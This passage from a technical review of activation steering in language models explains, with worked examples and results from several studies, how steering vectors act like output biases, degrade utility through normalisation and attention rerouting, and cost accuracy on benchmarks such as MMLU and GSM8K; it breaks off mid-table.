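As in the log-odds formula, steering changes this by the same amount for every prompt, here m·v·(w_C − w_E). If v also points along the difference between the two labels' weights, so that v = k(w_C − w_E) for some number k, the change is

β = m·k·‖w_C − w_E‖²

and no part of v is left over to do anything else. Except for spillover onto tokens with similar weights, adding β to the score of C would have the same effect. For example, if w_C = (1, 0), w_E = (0, 1), v = (1, −1) and m = 2, then β = 4. A prompt with log-odds of −3 ends up at 1 and changes its answer, while one at −5 ends up at −1 and doesn't. The single-matrix model of Taimeskhanov and colleagues has the same property, because it has no further layers after the steered activation. In a real model steered a few layers earlier, the equivalence is approximate at best.

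Yuan and Vlachos (2026), in *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models*, found a steer that behaved much like this. Their models had to decide whether one statement follows from another or contradicts it, as "Alice is married to Alice" contradicts "Alice is married to Bob". Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct answered "entailment" almost every time and missed all 4,957 contradictions in one test set. The researchers made a difference-in-means vector from its successes and failures and steered with it at layer 13 of 16. But the vector included the difference between the labels, because the model wrote "contradiction" when it got a contradiction right and "entailment" when it got one wrong.

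The vector seems to have pushed the model toward answering "contradiction" rather than repaired its reasoning. When the researchers applied it only to contradictions, accuracy rose to 100%. When they applied it to 500 cases of entailment, accuracy fell to 40.4%, from 99.6% without steering, and the model wrongly labelled 298 cases as contradictions.

The model wrote out its reasoning before giving a label, so Yuan and Vlachos could steer the two parts separately. Steering only at the final label token reproduced the full recovery on contradictions, while steering only during the reasoning tokens recovered none. This is their clearest evidence that the vector overrode the answer without improving the reasoning.

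The steer scored the same as a plain output bias, a constant of 3 applied directly to the label scores. With a gate that switched on exactly when the correct answer was "contradiction", both methods scored 100%, because any sufficiently strong push toward that word would then succeed. Without the gate, both scored 68.3% on the full dataset.

The two methods also had identical accuracy on three other reasoning tests of 100 questions each, at 50%, 29% and 46%. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the steered model answered "contradiction" to every question, and any two methods that do this must get the same score. Yuan and Vlachos did not measure the angle between their vector and the label weights, so the alignment that the algebra requires is inferred from the model's behaviour.

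A constant bias can still be useful. Suppose a model scores "entailment" above "contradiction" by 4 on true entailments and by only 1 on contradictions. Its scores already separate the two cases, and a push of 2.5 toward "contradiction" would make every answer correct. Yuan and Vlachos write that no strength restored correct answers on contradictions without ruining those on entailments, but their table lists 100% accuracy on the source data at strengths between 0.25 and 1.0. If the table is right, the model may have needed only a different threshold, and accuracy collapsed because the steer was too strong.

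The main result comes from one 1-billion-parameter model, one kind of task and a late layer. The test on a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model is hard to interpret because that model got only 45% of the entailment cases right before steering. Shih and colleagues' function-vector comparison covers one task and one layer in each of two models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Neither paper shows how often steering in general only biases the output.

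### Earlier layers and written reasoning

The layer probably matters a lot, since a vector added near the end has little computation left to influence. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*, using three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters that choose among tools such as a calendar or a weather service. They steered the models from one tool to another, then removed the part of the vector that directly raised the scores of the tools' names. With that part removed, steering at the last layer switched at most 2 of 210 pairs, while at selected middle layers 92% to 100% of the switches still occurred. Steering in the middle layers of these models therefore did more than directly push the name. The researchers counted only whether the model named the target tool, and most targets didn't suit the request, so the switches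 aren't evidence of sound reasoning.

The effect of a steer also depends on when it acts, because each word a model writes becomes input for the words that follow. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) trained a last-layer vector to improve the maths scores of Qwen2.5-Math-7B. It mainly made the model start its answer with "To". Adding "To" to the end of the prompt, with no steering, gave about three quarters of the improvement. An output push can therefore change all the reasoning that follows if it acts on the first word, but it can only override the reasoning if it acts on the final label.

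Cox and colleagues steered at every token after the prompt, so their vectors could do both. They tested five models of 1.5 to 9 billion parameters on yes-or-no questions and had GPT-5-mini classify the reasoning whenever steering had made a correct answer wrong. In a sample of 200 such cases:

- 47 invented a false premise that supported the new answer, such as that Lionel Messi is a basketball player
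- 40 had true premises and a conclusion that didn't follow, as with the limes
- 108 had both faults
- 5 counted as sound, which must be mistakes by the classifier

The invented premises suggest that steering often affected the reasoning as well as the answer. But the researchers didn't test turning off the steer before the final answer, so they can't tell how much of the effect came from steering the last few tokens directly.

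These models' answers may not have depended much on the written reasoning in the first place. When Cox and colleagues replaced the reasoning with an ellipsis, at most 20% of answers changed in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task. GPT-OSS 20B, which OpenAI trained to reason before answering, was much harder to steer. The same method changed its answers hardly more often than random vectors did. Cox and colleagues suggest that such models depend more on the reasoning they write, though the team tested only one model of this kind.

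## Why strong steering damages the answer

Strong steering can harm a model's performance on the task without producing the target behaviour. When Bigelow and colleagues steered a model strongly, it lost coherence and its answers moved back toward 50/50.

Researchers have worked out two explanations mathematically. One is that steering moves activations outside the range that the later layers learned to process. The other is that it draws attention away from the words in the prompt that the model needs. Both could apply to the same answer.

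### Preference and utility

Measuring the target behaviour and the task separately helps in studying the damage. *Why Steering Works* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks for a short restaurant review while a steer favours positive sentiment. A review that calls the food terrible goes against the steer but is still valid, whereas an output like "food food wonderful ??? service 19% ##" contains a positive word but isn't a review. The paper uses "preference" for the model's lean toward the target behaviour and "utility" for its ability to produce a valid answer, whichever way that answer leans.

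They measure both with a pair of reference answers to the same prompt, one that shows the target behaviour and one that shows its opposite. If P₊ and P₋ are the probabilities that the model writes these two answers, then

preference log-odds = log(P₊ / P₋)

utility log-odds = log[(P₊ + P₋) / (1 − P₊ − P₋)]

The formulas assume that the model gives a valid answer with probability U and that a valid answer is positive with probability p, so the two probabilities are P₊ = U·p and P₋ = U·(1 − p). Their ratio is p/(1 − p), which depends only on the preference, and their sum is U.

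Suppose the positive review has a probability of 0.30 and the negative one 0.10. The preference log-odds are log(0.30/0.10) = 1.10, and the utility log-odds are log(0.40/0.60) = −0.41. Steering then changes the probabilities to 0.18 and 0.02. Preference rises to log(0.18/0.02) = 2.20, while utility falls to log(0.20/0.80) = −1.39. The positive review has become less likely, falling from 0.30 to 0.18. Its odds relative to the negative review improved only because the negative review lost a larger share of its probability. The probability that both reviews lost went to other outputs.

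Those other outputs aren't necessarily bad. The utility formula treats the two reference answers as the only valid ones, so a different but equally good review counts as a failure. Long answers make this worse, because the probability of any exact text shrinks with every token. When the two answers differ in length, Xu and colleagues sometimes use the average loss per token instead. This makes the answers easier to compare, but the results are no longer probabilities of whole answers. For example, typical per-token probabilities of 0.6 and 0.5 would add up to 1.1, making the utility log-odds undefined. The safest interpretation of utility is as a measure of how far the model has moved from two known good answers.

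### What happens as the strength grows

Xu and colleagues measured both quantities over a range of steering strengths in Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-7B. They used questions about psychopathic attitudes, open-ended questions about seeking power, and ten concepts from AxBench. Besides steering vectors, they tested editing one weight matrix directly and adding a small trainable correction to it (LoRA), and they scaled these weight changes by m in the same way.

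Preference changed roughly linearly with m near zero, as the log-odds formula predicts, then curved and levelled off. Utility was highest around m = 0, fell as steering became stronger in either direction, then levelled off. The curves looked much the same for weight changes as for steering vectors, so the damage is not limited to adding a vector at run time.

According to Xu and colleagues, the activations a model produces on ordinary text fill only a small part of the available space. They call this part the activation manifold, and the model's later layers learned to process activations from it. Steering moves an activation along a straight line, and a long enough step takes it off the manifold, where the later layers may handle it badly.

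To turn this into a formula, they define a validity factor D(m), which stands for how well the rest of the model can still process the steered activation. It is at most 1 and shrinks with distance from the familiar region:

D(m) = [1 + (m − m₀)²/L]^(−t)

Here m₀ is the strength at which the line meets the familiar region, L sets how far the activation can move before validity drops much, and t sets how quickly it drops after that. All three can differ between positive and negative steering. The factor then scales both quantities:

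preference log-odds = (a·m + c)·D(m) + b

utility log-odds = u·D(m) + b′

Here, a is the slope from the earlier log-odds formula, and the other letters are constants. While D(m) stays near 1, preference is linear in m. Xu and colleagues assume that the steering vector has almost no component along the direction that matters for utility, so utility has no term in m of its own and can fall only through the loss of validity.

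The table shows the results for the illustrative values m₀ = 0, L = 4, t = 0.5, a = 2, c = b = 0, u = 3 and b′ = −1.

| Steering strength m | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validity D(m) | 1 | 0.89 | 0.71 | 0.45 | 0.24 |
| Preference log-odds | 0 | 1.79 | 2.83 | 3.58 | 3.88 |
| Utility log-odds | 2 | 1.68 | 1.12 | 0.34 | −0.27 |

The first unit of steering raises preference by 1.79 and lowers utility by 0.32. Going from m = 4 to m = 8 raises preference by only 0.30 and lowers utility by 0.61. With a larger t, validity falls faster than m grows, and preference eventually drops back toward b. That would explain why the probabilities drifted back to 50% in Bigelow and colleagues' experiment.

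### How good the evidence is for the activation-range account

The curves fit the measurements closely, with R² above 0.95 in most of the combinations that Xu and colleagues tested. An R² of 1 means a perfect fit, and 0 means the curve does no better than the average. But the preference curve has nine adjustable numbers and the utility curve has eight, counting the separate values for positive and negative m. Curves that flexible would fit most smooth shapes that bend and level off.

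As a harder test, Xu and colleagues fitted the curves on training prompts and applied them unchanged to test prompts. The utility curves for steering vectors predicted the new data well, with R² of at least 0.96 in 17 of 18 combinations and 0.37 in the other. The preference curves were less reliable. For steering vectors, R² was between 0.65 and 0.80 on AxBench and slightly below zero for one difference-in-means vector for psychopathy. For weight changes, it fell as low as −12, far worse than guessing the average. Some of this could be noise, since the AxBench test set had only eight prompts per concept.

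More importantly, these fits never measure how far the activations moved from their normal range. That distance is inferred from the damage it is supposed to explain. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) provides more direct evidence, using simple questions such as "What is four days after Monday?" It compares steering in a straight line with steering along a curved path fitted to the model's natural activations. The curved path produced smooth, orderly changes from one answer to the next, while the straight line led to outputs far from the model's usual behaviour. So the path affects the output, at least for concepts with a clear order like the days of the week.

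An activation can fall outside the normal range without damaging the answer. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (2026) proves that steering almost always produces activations that no prompt could produce, even when the steering is weak. Since weak steering often does little harm, the damage must depend on how far the activation moves, or in which direction. The paper leaves the question of distance to future work. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) reports that many kinds of intervention push activations away from their natural distribution. Some of these shifts are harmless, while others activate computations that the network would not normally use.

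### Normalisation and the loss of the prompt

At very high strengths, normalisation explains the damage more simply, without any assumption about a familiar region. Before each attention or feedforward block, the model rescales the residual stream activation to a standard size. A long steering vector then makes up most of the rescaled activation, leaving little of the other information.

Suppose an activation is (0, 2), where the second number carries information from the prompt, and the steering vector is (1, 0). Without steering, the activation rescales to (0, 1), which has length 1. Adding the steering vector multiplied by m = 2 gives (2, 2), which rescales to (0.71, 0.71). With m = 20, the result is (20, 2), which rescales to about (1.00, 0.10). The second number is still 2 before rescaling, but the next block receives only about a tenth of the original signal from the prompt.

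Taimeskhanov and colleagues proved that, in the limit of large m, the final scores depend on the steering vector alone, so the model gives the same output whatever the prompt. This happens because the blocks after the steered layer receive only normalised activations, so their contributions stay bounded while m·v keeps growing. When the model was steered toward joy at m = 200, the most likely next tokens included "happiness", "ecstatic" and "laughter". At some strengths, punctuation marks became the most likely tokens instead, and the text degenerated without expressing the concept.

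They also worked out how the damage begins, measuring it by cross-entropy, the quantity that training minimises. Cross-entropy is the average of −log P, where P is the probability the model gives to the token that actually comes next. When the steering strength m is close to 0, the increase in cross-entropy is proportional to m², so half the strength does about a quarter of the damage. The effect on preference is roughly proportional to m, so weak steering can shift preference with comparatively little damage. In tests on a million tokens of web text, cross-entropy rose in this way near zero and levelled off at high strengths, once the prompt no longer affected the output.

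The theorem implies that any steering makes the model worse on average, but it assumes a model that already predicts its training data perfectly. Real models have room for improvement, and Xu and colleagues found that a very small m sometimes raised utility a little.

### Training a vector to protect utility

If utility falls because a vector points out of the familiar region, a vector that points in a better direction should cost less. Xu and colleagues' training method, SPLIT, searches for one. With L₊ = −log P₊ and L₋ = −log P₋ as the losses on the two reference answers, it minimises

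λ₊·L₊ + λ₋·L₋ + γ·max(0, θ − (L₋ − L₊))

The first two terms penalise a vector that makes either reference answer less likely, including the one it steers against. The third term penalises the vector only while the preference log-odds, which equal L₋ − L₊, are below a chosen margin θ. In the restaurant example, the losses are 1.20 and 2.30, so the preference log-odds are 1.10 and a margin of 2 would leave a penalty of 0.90γ. The weights λ₊, λ₋ and γ set the balance between keeping both answers likely and reaching the margin.

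On the psychopathy questions, SPLIT vectors raised accuracy from 50% without steering to 99% in Gemma and 98% in Qwen. Difference-in-means vectors reached only 53% and 55%. Vectors trained with ordinary supervised training reached 97% in both models, so most of the gain came from training a vector rather than from SPLIT's particular training method.

The AxBench results are more directly relevant to the trade-off. A language model scored the answers from 0 to 2 on whether they expressed the concept, followed the instruction and read fluently. Xu and colleagues combined the three scores in a harmonic mean, which falls sharply if any one of them is low. In Gemma, SPLIT vectors scored 1.65, compared with 1.56 for Reference-free Preference Steering and 1.06 for difference in means. In Qwen, SPLIT scored 1.65 and Reference-free Preference Steering 1.64, a difference too small to rank them on 80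 test prompts. SPLIT also raised the concept score in both models, so part of its lead may come from stronger steering rather than better-preserved answers.

### When the task requires the opposite answer

The method treats preference and utility as independent, which is reasonable when the user doesn't care which way the answer leans. That assumption fails when the steering opposes the user's request. For example, if the user asks for a harsh review and the steering favours positive ones, a positive review is a wrong answer.

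Suppose that, without steering, the model writes the harsh reference review with probability 0.40 and the glowing one with probability 0.02. A positive steer changes these to 0.05 and 0.37. The preference log-odds go from −3.00 to 2.00. The utility log-odds stay at −0.32, because the two probabilities add up to 0.42 both times. By this measure the steer did no damage, yet the chance of getting the review the user asked for fell from 0.40 to 0.05.

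A developer can avoid the mistake by scoring only the requested answer whenever the prompt rules out the other one. The published curves don't use this scoring, so they show how steering degrades text in general and probably understate the damage when steering conflicts with the task.

Independence may also fail if a model represents more concepts than its space has dimensions. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* that a space with d dimensions has room for at most d directions at right angles to one another. A flat sheet of paper, for example, has room for only two. With more than d concepts, some of their directions must overlap. A steering vector may then have a small component along a direction that matters for the task, and utility would gain a term in m after all. This term could raise or lower utility,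 which might explain the slight improvements at small m. Xu and colleagues suggest instead that the unsteered activation may not lie exactly at the best point.

### Attention rerouting

A steered model can also write fluent, sensible-looking text and still fail the task. *Don't Lose Focus* (Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik, 2026) gives an example from GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. The task was to work out the total for a pizza delivery, given a cost of $15 and a tip of one fifth. When steered toward power-seeking, Llama-3.1-8B replied that it couldn't solve the problem because the cost of the pizza was not provided. The reply is coherent and looks as if the model simply missed the number.

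The proposed cause lies in how attention heads choose what to read. For the token it is processing, a head computes a query, a list of d' numbers. It also computes a key of the same length for that token and every earlier one. The score between query q and key k is their product divided by √d':

score = ⟨q, k⟩ / √d'

where ⟨q, k⟩ means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. The softmax function turns the scores into attention weights that sum to 1, and the head collects information from the tokens in proportion to those weights.

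Luo and colleagues studied query steering, a method from *DISCO* (2025) that adds a vector r to the queries instead of the residual stream. The new score is

⟨q + m·r, k⟩ / √d' = ⟨q, k⟩ / √d' + m⟨r, k⟩ / √d'

so steering adds m⟨r, k⟩/√d' to the score of each token. The softmax depends only on differences between scores, and adding the same amount to all of them changes nothing. What matters for two tokens with keys k₁ and k₂ is therefore

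m⟨r, k₁ − k₂⟩ / √d'

The more the steering vector aligns with the difference between two tokens' keys, the more attention shifts from one token to the other.

Suppose a prompt has two tokens, the price of the pizza with a score of 2 and an unimportant word with a score of 0. The softmax gives the price a weight of e²/(e² + 1) = 0.88. If steering adds 1 to both scores, they become 3 and 1, and the price's weight stays at 0.88. If steering instead subtracts 1 from the price's score and adds 1 to the other word's, both scores are 1 and the price's weight falls to 0.50. Doubling this second change makes the scores 0 and 2, and the price's weight falls to 0.12.

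### Focus tokens and tail tokens

Real prompts have hundreds of tokens, but most attention heads concentrate on a few of them. Luo and colleagues found that in contexts of about 250 tokens, fewer than 30 tokens received 80% of a head's attention. They call the smallest set of tokens that receives this share the focus tokens, and the rest the tail tokens.

Attention shifts within the focus set or the tail may be harmless, but shifts from the focus tokens to the tail are dangerous. If steering lowers the score of every focus token by g relative to every tail token, the log-odds of the focus set's total weight fall by g. A total weight of 0.80 then drops to about 0.60 when g is 1 and about 0.35 when g is 2.

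Luo and colleagues measured how often this happened on ordinary tasks, using a power-seeking vector at m = 4. Across all heads and generated tokens, the focus set lost at least 0.10 of the total attention weight in 31% of cases and at least 0.25 in 10%. Stronger steering made these losses more common.

They then looked for the pizza mistake in 100 maths problems, using the same kind of steer at m = 5. Accuracy fell from 75% to 53%, and in 11 answers the model wrongly stated that necessary information was missing, which it never did without steering. In one of these, it correctly halved the speed of a car in the fast lane to get the speed of a slower car, then wrote that it didn't know how fast the first car was going. Since accuracy fell by 22 points, these false claims can explain at most half of the additional errors. The others may also come from misplaced attention, but the count doesn't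 show this.

### Removing only the harmful part

Query steering acts only through the attention weights, so a vector r that leaves them all unchanged, because ⟨r, k⟩ is the same for every token, has no effect. Luo and colleagues tried to limit the change in attention by removing from r the directions in which keys vary most, an approach adapted from AlphaSteer, a method for the residual stream. Task accuracy recovered, but the steering effect had largely disappeared by the time they had removed directions that made up just 20% of the variation. The directions that help steering overlap heavily with those that distinguish one token from another.

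Their own method, Steering via Key-Orthogonal Projections (SKOP), is more selective. It removes the part of the vector that shifts attention between focus and tail tokens and leaves the rest, so that steering can still redistribute attention within each set. It works in four steps:

1. Run the unsteered model on ordinary tasks and record each head's focus and tail tokens. Luo and colleagues used 4,000 examples, and this took less than five minutes on one GPU.
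2. Subtract the keys of tail tokens from the keys of focus tokens, and find the few directions that make up 90% of the squared size of these differences.
3. Remove those directions from the steering vector. If the columns of a matrix U hold them, the new vector is r̃ = r − U·Uᵀ·r.
4. Make this correction only in the fifth of heads whose steering vectors disturb the focus–tail gap most for their length. The other heads keep their original vectors.

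In a small example, two focus tokens have the keys (3, 1) and (3, −1), and a tail token has the key (0, 0). The first coordinate accounts for 90% of the squared size of the differences between the focus and tail keys. If the steering vector is (−1, 1) and m/√d' is 1, steering adds −2 and −4 to the focus tokens' scores and 0 to the tail token's, so attention shifts to the tail. SKOP removes the first coordinate of the steering vector, leaving (0, 1), which adds 1, −1 and 0 instead. Attention still moves between the two focus tokens, but their average score relative to the tail is unchanged.

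### How well SKOP works

Luo and colleagues steered Llama-3.1-8B toward truthfulness, power-seeking, wealth-seeking and corrigibility. For each behaviour, they chose the strength that gave the highest steering score, then tested the steered model at that strength on four unrelated benchmarks: IFBench (following precise instructions), ARC (science questions), HellaSwag (picking a plausible continuation) and GSM8K. The benchmark results below are percentages averaged over the four behaviours.

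| | Truthfulness (%) | Power-seeking (1–4) | IFBench | ARC | HellaSwag | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 46.1 | 1.83 | 26.2 | 66.3 | 70.5 | 75.2 |
| Query steering | 66.1 | 2.55 | 11.5 | 34.2 | 38.3 | 22.5 |
| SKOP | 65.9 | 2.51 | 25.0 | 65.0 | 65.2 | 66.6 |

Query steering lowered benchmark scores by an average of 33 points, while SKOP lowered them by 4 and had nearly the same effect on the target behaviours. SKOP also kept more task accuracy than CAST, a method that steers only on selected inputs. Query steering probably does more damage here than in normal use, because the researchers chose its strength without regard to the benchmarks. A developer who saw GSM8K accuracy fall to 22.5% would reduce the strength. The GSM8K figures also come from only 100 questions.

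Gemma-2-9B gave similar results on the tasks, with a benchmark average of 57 without steering, 25 with query steering and 50 with SKOP. SKOP's effect on steering strength is less clear, because the paper lists two different power-seeking scores for plain query steering. With a score of 2.25, SKOP strengthened the steering relative to the 1.93 in the main comparison, but lost about a third of the effect relative to the 2.61 in a test of SKOP's settings.

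The direction of SKOP's steering vectors matters as well as their length. Luo and colleagues tested this by shrinking the original vectors in the high-risk heads to the length they had after SKOP's correction. The shrunken vectors scored 64.5 on truthfulness, close to SKOP's 64.1, but average accuracy on HellaSwag and GSM8K was only 36.4%, compared with 62.6% for SKOP.

In a more direct test of rerouting, the researchers steered only the high-risk heads and split the vectors into the part that SKOP keeps and the part it removes. The full vectors raised truthfulness by 8.4 points and lowered accuracy on the same two benchmarks by 29.1. The part that SKOP keeps raised truthfulness by 7.4 points and lowered accuracy by 6.0. The part it removes raised truthfulness by only 1.7 points and lowered accuracy by 18.4, and it also moved far more attention away from the focus tokens. This is good evidence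 that focus-to-tail rerouting causes much of the damage in query steering. Rerouting probably isn't the only cause, since the part that SKOP keeps also lowers accuracy.

### Finding a fact in a long text

Rerouting should matter most when the answer depends on a few tokens among thousands. Luo and colleagues tested this by asking Llama-3.1-8B to find a fact hidden in a long text while steering it to put its whole answer in quotation marks. Using quotation marks doesn't conflict with finding the fact.

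| | 1,000 tokens | 4,000 tokens | 16,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct retrieval, no steering | 100% | 99.8% | 97.8% |
| Correct retrieval, query steering | 99.5% | 89.1% | 72.6% |
| Correct retrieval, SKOP | 99.8% | 95.0% | 88.2% |
| Quotation marks, query steering | 88.5% | 65.5% | 36.4% |
| Quotation marks, SKOP | 84.6% | 79.8% | 71.6% |

A steer that seemed to barely affect accuracy at a context length of 1,000 tokens lowered it by about 25 points at 16,000. The steer also lost more than half of its effect on the format. SKOP reduced both problems but didn't eliminate either. The test covers only one model and one formatting instruction, but it suggests that developers should check a steer at the context lengths they expect to use.

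### Steering in the residual stream

Luo and colleagues' derivation covers steering of attention queries. Most of the methods in the earlier sections, including CAA, steer the residual stream, where the effect doesn't reduce to a single term. A vector added there changes the queries, the keys, the information that heads collect and the input to the feedforward blocks.

*DISCO* proves that adding the same vector to every key leaves attention unchanged, because it adds the same amount to every score for a given query and the softmax cancels it. But CAA adds its vector only after the user's prompt, so the keys of the answer shift while those of the prompt do not, and the effect may not cancel. In principle, this could move attention from the request to the model's own answer, or the other way.

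The best available test suggests that rerouting plays a smaller part when steering is applied to the residual stream, at least in producing the target behaviour. In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) steered refusal in three models of 2 to 8 billion parameters. Freezing all attention weights at their unsteered values reduced the steering effect by only 8.83% on average, while freezing the information that the heads collect reduced it by 64%. If this holds for other behaviours, a developer could freeze the attention weights and keep most of the steering effect. Cheng and colleagues didn't measure whether this would also protect performance on the user's task.

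Some steers change attention on purpose. *To Copy or Not to Copy* (2026) covers prompts that contradict a model's memory, and steers the model toward either repeating the prompt or relying on that memory. It describes the steer toward memory as one that "actively blinds the model to the context". If a user's question depends on that context, the steer's intended effect would damage the answer.

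## How much task accuracy steering costs

Estimates of how much steering reduces accuracy range from almost nothing to more than 40 percentage points, even among open models of similar size. Most come from MMLU, which covers 57 subjects and offers four options per question, so guessing scores about 25%. Much of the variation comes from differences in how strongly the researchers steered and whether their tests could detect the damage.

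### Large losses with Auto Steer

Auto Steer, a tool from the interpretability company Goodfire, turns a request such as "be funny" into a steer. It generates examples with and without the behaviour, finds the sparse-autoencoder latents that best distinguish them, and chooses a value for each. Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues tested it in *Mind the Performance Gap* (2026), using 14 requests and 171 MMLU questions, three from each subject. Two Llama models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, wrote out their reasoning before answering. GPT-4o-mini then scored each response from 1 to 5 for coherence and for how well it showed the requested behaviour. For comparison, the researchers also put the request in the prompt, with and without the steer.

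| | No request | Prompt | Auto Steer | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B: accuracy | 64.1% | 66.2% | 46.3% | 52.9% |
| Llama 8B: behaviour | 2.78 | 2.98 | 3.34 | 3.86 |
| Llama 8B: coherence | 4.6 | 4.6 | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| Llama 70B: accuracy | 85.5% | 86.9% | 73.4% | 79.0% |
| Llama 70B: behaviour | 3.09 | 3.11 | 3.57 | 3.33 |
| Llama 70B: coherence | 4.9 | 4.9 | 3.9 | 4.4 |

Auto Steer lowered accuracy by an average of 18 points in the 8B model and 12 points in the 70B model, but the drop varied widely between requests. In the 8B model, "educational" lowered accuracy from 66.1% to 24.7%, and "humorous" and "emotional" lowered it to about 33%. "Concise" and "diplomatic" lowered it only to 60.8%, a drop that could be due to chance with 171 questions. The 70B model scored 62.0% with "educational" and 36.3% with "motivational".

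A score of 24.7% could come from guessing or from missing answer tags. The researchers counted a reply as wrong if it lacked the tag that marks the final answer, and such replies were usually incoherent. A model that left out the tag in 63% of its replies but got 66% of its tagged answers right would also score about 25%. The steered answers were useless for the task either way, but we can't tell from the score whether the model had lost the knowledge or only the ability to present it.

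Prompting did not reduce accuracy, but it raised the 70B model's behaviour score by only 0.02. In the more informative 8B comparison, the prompt achieved about a third of Auto Steer's gain in behaviour without any loss of accuracy. Adding the prompt to steering recovered some accuracy in both models.

Sprejer and colleagues tested only the default strength, so a weaker steer might have done much less harm. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, varied the strength in a comparison of 23 methods, including prompting and fine-tuning, on the 2- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2. No activation method expressed the target concept more strongly than prompting without also causing more side effects overall. Prompting's advantage is therefore not limited to Auto Steer or its default settings. (*How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) examines the same trade-off between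 behaviour and capability for CAA.)

The problem was known before 2026. Anthropic's 2024 study of social bias in Claude 3 Sonnet found that setting latents to extreme values made the text less coherent and affected other behaviours unpredictably.

### Losing track of the question

Simpler steering vectors can also make replies much less relevant and coherent. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, made difference-in-means vectors for 50 behaviours and added them at layer 15 of Llama 3.1 8B. GPT-4.1 scored each reply from 0 to 100 on how well it showed the behaviour, its coherence and its relevance to the question. Average relevance was 44.0 with steering, compared with 78.6 and 82.4 for two models that received the persona in the prompt. Average coherence was 49.3 with steering and about 88 for the prompted models.

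How well steering worked depended heavily on the type of behaviour. For personality traits such as extraversion, steering scored 90.8 and prompting the same model scored 87.9. For misaligned behaviours such as deception, the scores were 71.3 and 69.4. But for personas such as a pirate or a vegan, steering scored 67.1 and prompting 88.7, and for public figures such as Marie Curie, the scores were 51.4 and 89.1. Bas and Novak conclude that steering can amplify a disposition but can't supply the facts needed to imitate Marie Curie convincingly. Relevance and coherence fell as steering strength increased for every type of behaviour, and quality fell earliest for public figures.

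A well-chosen steer probably does less harm than the overall averages suggest. Bas and Novak tried strengths from 1 to 20, and relevance and coherence approached zero at the top. They describe the averages as covering all trials, which would include strengths that no developer would use. Relevance also doesn't measure accuracy, since a relevant reply can be wrong.

### Made-up facts in summaries

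Summaries are closer to everyday use, and a reader can check them against the source text. In *Beyond Multiple Choice*, Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2025) steered 13 models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters as the models summarised chats, news articles and scientific papers. They used difference-in-means vectors to steer topic, sentiment, readability or toxicity, with m between −5 and 5. They measured quality by comparing the summaries with human-written ones and checking for repetition.

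Quality held up at low strengths and dropped substantially once the steering strength m went above 2 in either direction. As steering got stronger, the models first made up facts that suited the steer, such as happy events that weren't in the article, and then repeated words associated with the target. Sentiment steering produced more made-up facts than readability steering, which makes sense because a text can be simplified without changing its content. Toxicity steering, which works against the models' safety training, damaged quality at strengths just above 1.

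Prompting barely affected quality, but in small models it gave weaker control than steering. On a sentiment scale from −1 to 1, summaries from the 1-billion-parameter Llama averaged −0.08 with a neutral prompt and 0.27 with one that asked for optimism. Steering gave 0.20 at m = 1 and 0.79 at m = 2. In larger models, prompting and steering were about equally effective.

Combining a prompt with moderate steering gave the best results. In the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3, the combination shifted sentiment by about 0.5 at a steering strength of m = 0.5, while steering alone needed m of about 1.5 for the same shift. At higher strengths, the combination lowered quality more than steering alone did, so its advantage is that it allows weaker steering.

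The quality scores may miss some made-up facts, because a summary with one invented happy ending still shares most of its words with the human-written one. Braun and colleagues acknowledge that their automatic measures can't fully capture such subtle errors.

### Small losses on multiple-choice tests

*Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (Li, Fastowski and colleagues, 2026) reports that steering left general performance "virtually unchanged" in six models tested on MMLU and TriviaQA, a test of factual recall. The researchers used CAA vectors for three behaviours: preferring short-term rewards, opposing LGBTQ rights and claiming self-awareness. They applied each vector at m = 1.5 and m = −1.5.

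| Model | MMLU without steering | MMLU in the six steered runs | Largest change on TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 66.6% | 66.5–67.1% | 0.0 |
| Gemma 7B | 22.0% | 22.0% | 1.1 |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 59.6% | 51.1–56.0% | 3.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 46.1% | 42.9–58.4% | 0.0 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 78.2% | 75.0–78.4% | 0.0 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 82.7% | 81.1–81.4% | 0.0 |

Most of the changes are below 5 points, but several of the figures can't show whether steering did any harm. Gemma scored below chance on MMLU before steering, so the test could not have detected a loss of knowledge. The four Qwen models got exactly the same TriviaQA score in every run, which would be unlikely if steering had affected their answers. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen improved in five of its six steered runs, but its score before steering was suspiciously low. *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (Tang,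 Murillo and colleagues, 2026) reports about 70% for fine-tuned versions of the same model, so steering may only have put more of its answers in a readable format.

Steering lowered MMLU scores in all six Llama runs, by 6 points on average, whether the researchers added or subtracted the vector. General disruption explains this better than the traits themselves, since steering in one of the two directions should have been harmless if the traits were the problem. The two largest Qwen models lost little accuracy, which is the study's best evidence that moderate CAA steering can leave task accuracy largely intact.

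In *YaPO*, Bounhar, Elbadry and colleagues (2026) found even smaller changes when they steered the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 to answer questions about daily life according to a particular country's customs. Their method, also called YaPO, trains a vector in the latent space of a sparse autoencoder to make preferred answers more likely than rejected ones, and adds back the part of the activation that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct. Gemma scored 57.58% on MMLU without steering and between 56.7% and 57.7% when steered with YaPO or any of three other methods, including CAA.

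The MMLU scores would suggest that all four methods are safe. But when the model had to write its answers, CAA did serious damage. These are the averages for questions that name the country:

| | No steering | CAA | YaPO |
|---|---|---|---|
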